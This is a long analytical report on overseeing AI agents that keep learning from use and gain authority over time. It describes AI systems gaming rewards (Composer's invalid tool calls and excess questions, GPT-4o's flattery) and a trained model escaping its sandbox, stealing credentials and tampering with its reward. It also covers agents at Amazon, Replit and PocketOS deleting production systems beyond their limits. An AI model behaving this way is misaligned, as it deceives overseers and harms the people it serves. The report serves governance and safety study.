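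Cursor trains its Composer model mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a further stage of training on real use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from people's work with the current version. It converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and releases the new version if a set of tests finds no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release 33 versions in a week, or about 1,750 in a year.

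A technical reason for the hurry is that training works best on data that the current version produced. The older the data, the greater the risk that training strengthens one of the bot's habits beyond the point where it helps.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, one of the tests the company runs before each release. Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, who regularly replace them with harder ones. It scores whether the code works, how good the code is, and how the model behaves towards the user. A separate test covers vague requests. These checks are more thorough than those many companies run on software they release once a year.

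Cursor also ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users at the same time. With live training, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes. Cursor builds the reward from users' responses, so the figures for edits and follow-ups are probably weaker evidence of quality than an independent code review would be.

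Composer also learned to cheat. To read a file or run a command, it has to call a software tool in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. A failed task could bring a negative reward but an invalid call brought none, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor discovered the problem.

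The other hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written. For example, if a good edit earned one point and a bad edit lost one, asking a question would score better on average whenever the edit was more likely to be bad than good. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants some of these questions, because an edit based on a vague request is often useless. But the reward function never began to favour editing again, however rarely Composer edited, so the share of responses with edits would have collapsed if Cursor had done nothing. Cursor caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

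Both hacks resemble the refund bot's requests for photographs. In each case, finishing the job risked a penalty, and the reward function did not penalize leaving it unfinished.

### Which cheats would real users notice?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, since the model can exploit every step from data collection to the calculation of the reward. But they argue that it also makes hacking harder to get away with. Cheating in a simulator just raises the score, whereas real users react when their work isn't done, which alerts developers to each attempted hack.

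Their own cases only modestly support this argument. Cursor found the excessive questions by monitoring, and Jackson and colleagues mention no complaints from users. A user who receives a sensible-looking question cannot see the edit Composer would otherwise have made, so only someone who compares thousands of conversations can see the pattern.

Engineers can also catch cheating in a simulator. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature removed from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted part of the code. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found and diagnosed both cases using AI agents as monitoring tools.

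Live training can be more realistic than training in a simulator. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and uses tricks in the simulator that it would not use in production. Training on real work reduces that mismatch. It also exposes the model to people, who are much harder to simulate than computers.

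But users sometimes like the cheating. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

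OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, and it went with the users. Two days after completing the release, it concluded the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and restored the previous version over about the next day. Users' approval was part of why a bad version went live, but wider use then helped to reveal the problem, which gives Cursor's argument some support.

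Users are also likely to miss harm that appears late. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security flaw might stay hidden for a year, and the edit that introduced it would look like a success because it stayed in the code. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user checks the result, which would make feedback less frequent but, it hopes, clearer.

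Some of the harm falls on people who give no feedback, such as a colleague who has to maintain tangled code or a customer whose data leaks. Similarly, a person who gives up on a valid $40 claim with the refund bot doesn't complain, so the bot's records look the same as if the person had realised the claim was mistaken.

Real users therefore help expose failures that annoy them right away. To catch other failures, someone has to decide in advance what to measure and keep that measure out of the bot's reward.

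### Does cheating spread?

The hacks described so far damage the work the bot was meant to do. If learning to cheat on one task also made a model misbehave on others, a company that tested a coding bot only on coding would miss most of the danger.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew could be cheated, taken from the company's real training programme. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version they started from never carried out an unauthorised attack.

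The model misbehaved when there was a score to raise. It appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or no harmful way to score well, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. This is a problem for approval, because the model looked safe in ordinary behavioural tests. However, the researchers had chosen the 80 environments for their flaws, and they regard the experiment as a plausible picture of a training run whose developers made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

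Other experiments found weaker effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested four openly available models. The researchers described possible hacks to the models, told them not to use these, and then trained them on programming tasks that allowed the hacks. All four learned to cheat under most settings. Most also misbehaved more outside those tasks, though not consistently, and mainly in a few tests. When the researchers instead taught the models about the hacks through invented documents, one of the smaller models framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test but gave misaligned answers in only about 2% to 6% of trials of three others. When they combined the two methods, the largest model misbehaved significantly less than before.

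Results at OpenAI were also mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that learned reward hacking through RL sabotaged oversight more often than a comparison model. GPT-4o trained on examples of hacking gave no misaligned answers on the study's main test, but its internal activity shifted towards a pattern that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona".

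Cheating in training can therefore spread to other behaviour, but it does not do so reliably, and no one knows how much it contributed to real incidents. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking a plausible risk factor for recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents found no single root cause, and the biased reasoning that most worried the company did not become more frequent during RL.

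A company that finds a reward hack in a language-model agent has reason to repeat the wider safety tests as well as correct the reward. A narrow controller like DoorDash's doesn't need those tests repeated.

### Reward Reports

Most documentation for AI systems describes a model at one moment. Gilbert and colleagues argue that this is too static for systems that learn from their own use, even if the company issues a new description with each version. These descriptions leave out why the designers chose a particular reward, what they expected to happen, and what evidence would change their minds. Gilbert and colleagues propose the *Reward Report*, a document that records these things and that the company revises throughout the system's life.

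A report has six parts. The first gives basic details, such as who runs the system and how to contact them. The second explains what the system optimises and why, and the third covers the people and institutions affected, including how someone can contest a decision. The last three describe the technical design, the tests and the plans for maintenance.

For the refund bot, the part on optimisation would contain the formula of one point per dollar and 50 per complaint. It would list any reward hacks known from similar systems and explain how the retailer avoids them. It would also name *oversight metrics*, measures that people watch but the reward leaves out. The share of claims still open after 14 days would be a good choice. Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to explain why each one is not part of the reward.

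The technical part would record how often the retailer retrains the bot and why. The maintenance part would set a date for the next review and define *update triggers*, events that require an earlier one. For example, the retailer might review the bot every quarter, or immediately if more than 5% of claims stayed open for 14 days. A changelog would record each revision, what prompted it and what the retailer learned.

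Had the retailer done this, it would probably have noticed the delays within a few weeks. Cursor's monitoring of Composer's editing rate served much the same purpose, whether or not the company had written the measure down in advance. But a Reward Report can only cover what its writers think to ask about. OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery in GPT-4o for some time but had not included it in the release tests.

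A report also cannot stop a release. Gilbert and colleagues drafted one for BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot that learned from users' feedback. Their questions included which outputs would force the designers to take the bot offline and who could veto its operation. A company can answer both questions and then ignore its answers. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion paper on public policy, suggests making the reports a standard part of certification so that regulators could monitor deployed systems.

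### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to submit it again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). That would make frequent retraining impractical, so the FDA lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without another submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

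In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a public webinar, officials explained that a plan has three parts. The first lists the intended changes. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the update for each change, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Officials recommended including only a few changes, each specific enough to test. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

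One example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it for speed, provided that its accuracy does not fall below a set level. If retraining makes it 20% faster and equally accurate, the manufacturer can release the new version and file the evidence. The manufacturer needs a new submission to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan does not cover that change. It also needs one to release a planned change that misses its pass mark.

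National Law Review notes that the guidance on these plans includes devices that update themselves automatically, which is sometimes called continuous learning. The FDA recommends that manufacturers set clear boundaries for these automatic updates. A plan also has to state how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, according to *Guidance Breakdown* by the consultancy The FDA Group.

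The guidance covers AI in devices generally and was not written for RL, but its logic also suits the refund bot. The retailer's risk committee could approve weekly retraining on claims for the same kinds of product, as long as the bot still paid at least 95% of valid test claims within 14 days. The bot would need separate approval to close a claim when the customer stops replying. A new reward function would also need separate approval, even if it fixes a hack, because it changes what the bot will learn to do. By that standard, Cursor's repairs to Composer's reward deserved closer review than the routine releases before and after them.

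The FDA also asks manufacturers to compare each modified version with the original device, which protects against slow drift. Suppose every new version of a coding bot makes 0.5% fewer edits than the one before, and engineers investigate only a fall of 2% or more. If they compare each version only with its predecessor, they will never investigate, even though after a week of releases every five hours the bot will be making about 15% fewer edits. Comparing each version with the original would show a fall of more than 2% at the fifth release, after about a day.

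### Can either method work every five hours?

No committee can read a new Reward Report 33 times a week, but none has to, because the reward function and the reasons for it usually stay the same between versions. Software can add each release and its test results to the changelog, and people can review the report on its normal schedule or when a trigger goes off. Gilbert and colleagues expected systems to move from daily or weekly retraining to real-time tuning, and they warned that this would make matters more complex.

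A change plan can work at this speed if software runs its tests. Cursor already runs automated tests on every version within its five-hour cycle. It would also need a person to approve the pass marks in advance, a fixed version for comparison, and a rule against waiving a failed test merely because users like the result. OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the GPT-4o update. It committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour at each launch, and to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when the A/B tests look good. People need time to make that kind of judgement, so it would be hard to repeat every five hours.

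Some measurements also take too long. Suppose 5% of the refund bot's customers complain, and the retailer wants to notice if a new version raises this to 5.5%. By a standard rule of thumb, it needs roughly 30,000 claims for each of the two versions, or three days' worth in total. In five hours it receives about 4,200. A company with Cursor's traffic could collect enough claims faster, but more traffic doesn't help when the measure itself includes a waiting period. The retailer can't know how many claims are still open after 14 days until 14 days have passed, and a bot updated every five hours would have gone through 67 more versions by then.

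A company can partly solve this by keeping some of its traffic on the approved version. It can then compare that version's outcomes over weeks with those of all the newer versions combined, and return everyone to the approved version if the newer ones do worse. This comparison will show that there is a problem, but not which release caused it.

Returning to an old version may not repair everything. OpenAI's restoration of the earlier GPT-4o took about 24 hours, nearly five of Composer's cycles. If each version learns from the last one's work, a bad habit can also survive in the stored data and return when training resumes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers, mostly on agents that update themselves from experience. It found plenty of work on blocking and containing bad updates, but little on repairing what had developed from them or checking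 that the problem did not return after the agent resumed learning.

Premise 1 is therefore right about approvals of a particular version, which can be out of date within hours. An approval of limits, pass marks and a reward function can last much longer, provided someone enforces them and the tests measure the right things. These conditions are easiest to meet for a narrow controller. With a language-model agent, even a well-designed plan will fail to catch some harmful changes before they show up in use.

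Companies can also release new versions less often. Cursor has a technical reason for releasing quickly, and a bad edit in a user's code is often easy to reverse. The retailer has less to gain from speed, and its most important measure takes two weeks to come in. If it released a new refund bot once a month, it could see how each version had affected customers before replacing it.

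## How bots gain decision rights nobody reviewed, and how limits can hold

A retailer could test every new version of its refund bot and still end up with a bot whose powers nobody had approved. Training affects how a bot tends to behave, but people set its permissions and change them, usually a little at a time and for sensible reasons. According to premise 2 of the argument about growth, a bot's decision rights expand in this way without fresh approval.

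How a bot learned makes little difference to whether it gains decision rights nobody reviewed. Narrow controllers have some protection, because adding a sixth setting to DoorDash's dispatch controller requires engineers to change the program and retrain it, which other people are likely to notice. But raising a bot's payment limit may take one edit to a settings file. Nearly all the evidence concerns AI agents built on language models, and most of it comes from programming, where people first used agents on a large scale.

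### From $50 to $200

The refund bot starts with a limit of $50. In March, the supervisor finds that they have accepted 99% of the bot's recommendations on claims between $50 and $75, and raises the limit to $75. In November, holiday returns pile up and customers wait four days for an answer, so the operations manager raises the limit to $100 for the season. Nobody lowers it in January. In April, the kitchen-appliance department starts using the bot. The department's typical claim is for $140, so it asks for a limit of $150 and gets it. In September, a new version of the bot earns the best test scores so far, and the product team raises the limit to $200.

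A reasonable manager could defend each of these steps, and none raises the limit by more than half. If the retailer's risk committee reviews only changes that double a limit, it will review none of them. But the limit is now four times what the committee approved, so the most the bot could pay in a day without human approval has risen from $1 million to $4 million.

Together, the four reasons don't justify a $200 limit. The supervisor's record covered claims up to $75. The backlog was a reason to hurry, and the appliance department's request showed only that a higher limit would be convenient. The test scores are relevant to the bot's competence, but the retailer wrote those tests when the limit was $50.

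The first step also removed a way to check the bot. While the supervisor decided claims of $50 to $75, the retailer could compare a person's judgement with the bot's, but it can't once the bot pays those claims alone. Even the 99% agreement rate may have meant little, because an overloaded supervisor approves almost every proposal without checking it, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

When the limit is raised, people tend to loosen other safeguards too. For example, the cut-out halts the bot when an hour's payments pass $30,000. At about 830 claims an hour and an average of $30, the bot pays about $25,000 and keeps running. When larger claims raise the average to $60, it pays about $50,000 an hour, and the cut-out halts it on ordinary days. Somebody will then raise the cut-out's threshold, probably without asking the committee.

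Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes the same pattern at banks and payment networks. Their payments agents began by flagging anomalies for a person to act on. The firms relaxed the confirmation requirement because the system was reliable, raised its thresholds because the business case was clear, and connected it to more software as they approved new uses. Saxena writes of this shift to high-risk systems that "no one made the decision at all," and the firms still governed them as the cautious pilots of 18 months earlier.

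Saxena's account rests on a year of conversations, names no firm and gives no figures. Saxena also works for the Responsible AI Institute, which offers a tool for assessing such systems. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) calls the pattern "authority creep" and ranks it among the dominant failures in practice. But the evidence it cites for this is Saxena's article, so the two publications amount to one source.

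### Permissions that never ask again

Somebody can look up a payment limit, but users of coding agents create permissions one click at a time, possibly without anyone else knowing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks before running a command, and the user can approve that single command or create a standing rule that allows all commands of the same kind.

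Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed a whole programming language, such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Almost everyone who had created such a rule had therefore allowed commands with practically no limit.

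The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Also, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

A standing rule lasts until someone deletes it, so the share of long-term users who have one can rise even if they create new rules less and less often. The growth therefore doesn't prove that people were becoming more careless, but it is the accumulation that premise 2 describes. The user makes one decision, perhaps about a harmless test script, and the rule then covers commands the user has never seen.

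These figures come from a company explaining why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. They also describe individual programmers, some of whom can damage only their own files. The same habit would do more harm at the retailer. If the supervisor clicks "always approve broken mugs" on a busy Friday, the bot will also approve every false claim of a broken mug.

### The engineer's access

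An agent that works under a person's login can gain a decision right that nobody granted it. In December 2025, AWS staff let Amazon's coding agent Kiro fix a bug. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Kiro inherited the elevated access an engineer had for their own job. This access let Kiro bypass the rule that two people must normally approve changes to live systems. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

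Gizmodo notes that the story comes from the Financial Times, which relied on anonymous Amazon employees. Amazon disputes much of it and blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer inquired about it.

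Amazon also denies part of the history. The Standard, drawing on Reuters, relays the newspaper's claim that AI tools were involved in at least two outages, and Wang and colleagues repeat it. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But according to The Decoder, the company said the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, which suggests that something did happen.

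The two sides agree on what matters most for premise 2. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to The Decoder. If so, nobody had decided that Kiro should be able to delete that environment without a second person's approval. It could do so because someone had given the engineer too much access, which the agent then used. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

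Wang and colleagues point out that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in an approval procedure along with the engineer's technical permissions, although the engineer was no longer making the decision. Borrowed logins can also confuse the record, because the agent's actions may be logged under the engineer's name. In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase recommends that firms be able to attribute and distinguish an agent's actions. That is much easier if each agent has its own credentials.

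### What 695 incidents can show

Wang and colleagues drew the Kiro case from two public databases of AI incidents. They searched 3,754 records for cases involving agents, checked the candidates against news reports, and kept 695 in which something went wrong between an agent and the people using or encountering it. Their definition of "agent" included chatbots and voice assistants. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several.

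Forty-four incidents, about 6%, were coded as overextended authority, in which permission given for one purpose gradually spread to wider activities. In 28 of them, the agent led and people only delegated, approved or observed. In the other 16, a person was involved at each step, and the agent typically disclosed something it should no longer have had access to.

The 6% does not measure how often bots in companies gain too much authority, because the databases mostly contain failures that reached the press, and a bot with excessive powers makes no news until it misuses them. The search also missed cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records it had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that it missed more than 200 in total. But some of the 44 cases have little to do with business decisions, such as the allegation that Apple's Siri recorded private conversations,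 which Apple settled for $95 million without admitting liability.

The study is best used to see how authority spreads. Neither database records how independently the agent was working or whether there was an approval step, so Wang and colleagues had to use the news reports to judge how independent it was.

### Permissions that outlive the task

A bot can keep its access to data after the owner has withdrawn permission. Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Wang and colleagues explain that the assistant was still using copies stored when the repositories were public, which included passwords and access keys.

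A permission can also be wider than its purpose from the start. A Cursor coding agent was doing a routine job on a test system for the company PocketOS when it found an access token issued for managing internet domain names. The token also allowed the deletion of live data, and in about nine seconds the agent used it to delete the company's production database and every backup stored with it. A refund bot has the same weakness if its limit is $50 but its key allows payments of up to $500.

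Some pilots turn into the real system without anyone approving the change, as Saxena describes. Others end, but their credentials keep working. Suppose the retailer tests a bot that offers discounts to customers who are about to leave. The results are disappointing, so the team abandons the bot, but nobody withdraws its key. A year later, the finance department lets every existing key issue refunds as well as discounts. The abandoned bot can now issue refunds, which were never part of its trial. Leftover credentials are probably a common risk, since only about a fifth of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

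### Authority handed to sub-agents

Agents increasingly create other agents to do part of a job. The refund bot might start a sub-agent to judge whether a photograph shows a broken mug. If the sub-agent runs with the same credentials, it can also make payments, even though the retailer never approved that. It is also an easy target, because it processes pictures sent in by strangers, and a fraudster could hide an instruction in one of them.

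Zhang and Zhang argue that a sub-agent should not automatically get all the powers of the agent that created it. They would limit each sub-agent to the powers its part of the job requires and record which grant its authority came from. The photograph checker, for example, needs to open one picture and return an answer, but it doesn't need a payment key.

Sub-agents can also multiply a limit that applies to each agent separately. If the retailer allows each agent to pay out $10,000 a day and the refund bot starts ten sub-agents with the same limit, together they can pay out $100,000 a day without any of them breaking a rule. There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the others. Wang and colleagues excluded failures that occurred entirely among agents unless they affected people.

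### Has the agent earned it?

People may give agents more freedom because the agents have proved reliable. The best evidence for this view is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all its actions about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, stopping it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

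Other results in the study support this reading. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

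The trend has other possible explanations. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some people may have been slow to change the setting. Those who stayed for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. They may also have interrupted more because their work was harder. The Decoder played down the increase, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, from 5% to 9% of turns, but 91% of turns still went uninterrupted.

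Interrupting an agent also doesn't change what it is permitted to do. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which helps with the current task but leaves a standing permission for Python commands in place. Interruption also depends on a person noticing in time, and nobody could have interrupted the agent that deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds.

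Trust may be easier to earn in programming than in other fields, because people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic accepts that the shift may be slower where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it. The retailer also has the problem that its bot can pay a false claim and everyone involved will seem satisfied.

The objection is right that automatic approval doesn't mean people have stopped supervising. They may also lose little oversight by using it, since people in a later Anthropic experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown. However, a user can have good reason to trust an agent with today's task without having reviewed everything the agent can now do, and Premise 2 is about that missing review.

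### Why instructions do not hold

Telling an agent its limits is the simplest way to restrict it, but the agent can still exceed them. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software firm Replit deleted a company's production database after the company's founder had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a prohibition in its instructions against other requests, so the prohibition doesn't physically prevent the agent from acting.

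An agent can also overstep its authority when no attacker is involved and nobody has expanded its permissions. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* with 648 simulated tasks. Agents could complete each task within their limits, but each also offered a tempting shortcut that broke them. In one task, agents had to draft a follow-up email using a contact record they had already received. Some also read private customer records and searched a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

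The researchers tested 13 language models, not including the most advanced ones now in use. The six that completed at least 90% of the tasks crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of their runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task in 92% of its runs but did so within bounds in only 40%. The models that crossed boundaries least often were mostly those that completed fewer tasks. The tasks seldom required crossing a boundary, since 86% of them were completed within bounds in at least one run.

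We can infer little about ordinary work from these rates, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if the model crossed the limit in at least two of eight trial runs. They call the benchmark a stress test. When they checked 20 tasks by hand, the permitted route was workable in only 70%. Some of the limits were also unwritten professional norms that a company could have spelled out. Still, the results don't support the idea that more capable models will respect limits better, so it makes sense to enforce important limits outside the model.

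### A ceiling with room beneath it

A hard limit in the payment system would have stopped the refund bot's drift, but it would also have kept the bot at $50 no matter how well it performed. Zhang and Zhang propose a way to let a bot's authority grow up to a fixed ceiling. The person granting the authority sets that ceiling, the bot's starting authority, and a list of changes after which the grant remains valid. A monitor that the bot cannot alter then checks every consequential action.

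Anyone, including the bot, may propose a different level of authority. Reductions take effect freely. Increases need evidence of a kind specified in the grant, and the monitor always applies

active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

where ∩ means whatever the two have in common. Suppose the committee grants the bot $50 with a ceiling of $100. If an audit supports $75, the limit rises to $75. If the appliance department proposes $150, the most it can get is $100, and anything higher requires a new grant from the committee. The drift from $50 to $200 would have stopped at its third step.

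Zhang and Zhang prove that nothing the bot learns or becomes can take its actions beyond the ceiling, provided that the following chain holds:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The proof is that if each set lies inside the next, the first must lie inside the last. The practical difficulty is making each link true. At PocketOS, the link between actual and requested effects failed because a token for managing domain names could delete a database. With Kiro, the agent's active authority came from an engineer's role and was not contained in any ceiling set for the agent. The proof also assumes that every consequential action passes through the monitor, so a second payment route that bypasses it would void the guarantee.

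The theorem limits the kinds of action a bot can take, but not how often it can take them. A bot with a ceiling of $100 per claim could still pay $100 to each of 20,000 people. Zhang and Zhang therefore attach a separate budget to each grant. The retailer would likewise need a ceiling on the daily total as well as on each claim.

The evidence for raising a bot's limit matters most with RL bots. Suppose the retailer raises the limit whenever complaints stay low. A bot can also keep complaints low by learning to make customers give up on their claims, and the retailer would then reward this cheating with a higher limit. If a higher limit also brought the bot more reward later, online training could favour whatever behaviour kept complaints low until the limit rose. Zhang and Zhang note that when an agent can produce the evidence itself, the ceiling is still the only firm guarantee. A tighter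 guarantee needs something the agent can't supply, such as an independent audit or a fresh human signature. For example, the retailer could have an independent auditor judge 500 claims between $50 and $75 without seeing the bot's recommendations.

The scheme exists only as mathematics, and Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often it would stop harmful actions or interrupt useful work. They also leave open how to choose the ceiling, and a committee that sets it at $500 to avoid being asked again will get very little protection. Imposing a ceiling needs no research, however, because companies have put spending limits on payment cards for decades.

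Joshi and colleagues have built a related prototype called AgenticRei. It checks each action against formal company rules before the action happens, and blocks anything the rules do not explicitly permit. In their example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment without a credential from the treasury. The threshold for "high value" is one of the rules, so raising it requires an authorised change. The system also logs which version of the rules it applied to each decision.

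In preliminary measurements on one computer, each check took less than a hundredth of a second, so checking the refund bot's 20,000 daily claims would take less than three and a half minutes. But the prototype only simulates verifying credentials, and Joshi and colleagues are still working to connect it to the agent software that companies use. People could also authorise every step from $50 to $200, one after another. The log would record who approved each increase, but someone would still need to compare the latest limit with the original.

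### When the bot or its surroundings change

A ceiling does not help if the bot has changed since the committee approved it, which is why Zhang and Zhang's scheme has a list of changes. If anything happens that is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next consequential action, even if that action is well below the ceiling. Relevant changes include a different model, a new tool, a new sub-agent, or a weaker approval procedure. The task can also change while the agent stays the same, as when a coding agent finishes testing a program and begins releasing it to customers.

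If a grant applied only to one exact version of Cursor's Composer, every release would suspend it. The list can instead work like a change plan approved in advance, covering changes in use as well as retraining. For the refund bot, it might permit monthly retraining but not use by another department. The appliance department's use of the bot would then have suspended the grant and forced a review.

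*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes recalculating an agent's authority from the evidence whenever something relevant changes. Evidence counts only if it is valid and applies to present conditions. For example, a trading agent may have passed its tests in calm markets. If prices begin to swing violently, the test results are still valid but no longer apply, so the agent's authority shrinks. It might have to trade smaller amounts, ask for approval, or only make recommendations. Its authority can recover when the evidence applies again, but never beyond a limit set by a person.

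Each change in an agent's authority gets a new version number, so the system can reject orders approved before the change. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order is carried out, the market turns and the agent's limit falls, creating version 42. A checkpoint at the end of the queue rejects the order because its version number is out of date. Without that check, the order would go through because it was acceptable when the agent made it.

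Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios in which a trading agent dealt with a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored the agent's authority and rejected outdated orders. These tests show that the mechanism can work as designed in one field when the tester decides what changes and when. A company would also have to detect the changes. The refund bot's monitor can detect a new department, but detecting that customers have learned to fake broken mugs would be much harder.

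The Responsible AI Institute's assessment tool rates an agent's risk as low, medium or high and requires a new assessment when the agent's authority, tools or access to data "materially changes". Saxena says the banks lacked this trigger, but reports no trial of it. The trigger relies on people to recognise a material change, and a manager could fairly call each of the refund bot's four increases immaterial, so the bot's authority could still grow without review. A fixed trigger, such as any limit 50% above the one in the last full assessment, would be harder to dispute.

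### Checking every action again

A simpler remedy, and the most widely used, is the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode. It examines each action the agent proposes and blocks those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Auto mode also ignores standing rules broad enough to let any program run. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams in August 2026, and said in October that it would soon do the same in most of its Claude apps.

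The check can catch an agent as it gains new powers. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Otherwise, the role could have stayed in place for years after everyone had forgotten the request.

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The improvement covered both attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it hadn't. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the miss rate in ordinary use may be lower. Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

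Auto mode suspends broad permissions, but they stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Its check judges whether an action is dangerous, which is different from whether anyone gave the agent the right to take it. A $190 refund is neither destructive nor suspicious, so a check of this kind would probably allow it whether the bot's limit was $50 or $200.

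### Permissions that run out

If the November increase had expired on January 15, the refund bot's limit would have gone back to $75 without anyone having to remember to lower it. An expiring permission ends unless someone renews it, so a bot doesn't keep its authority just because people forgot to revoke it.

Zhang and Zhang set the expiry by the number of consequential actions rather than by date. A grant for 600,000 refund decisions would last the retailer about a month. If a wave of fraud brought ten times as many claims, the grant would run out in three days, which is when someone should be reviewing the bot. A count does not work for an abandoned pilot, because an idle bot never uses up its allowance. A grant can have both a count and a date, and end at whichever limit comes first.

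If renewing an expiring grant takes one click, people will soon click without looking, as they do with "don't ask again". Returning the bot to its original limit when a grant expires would help, because a busy manager could then safely leave the renewal for later. Zhang and Zhang have not tested expiring grants, and none of the other works measures how often people would renew them without thought.

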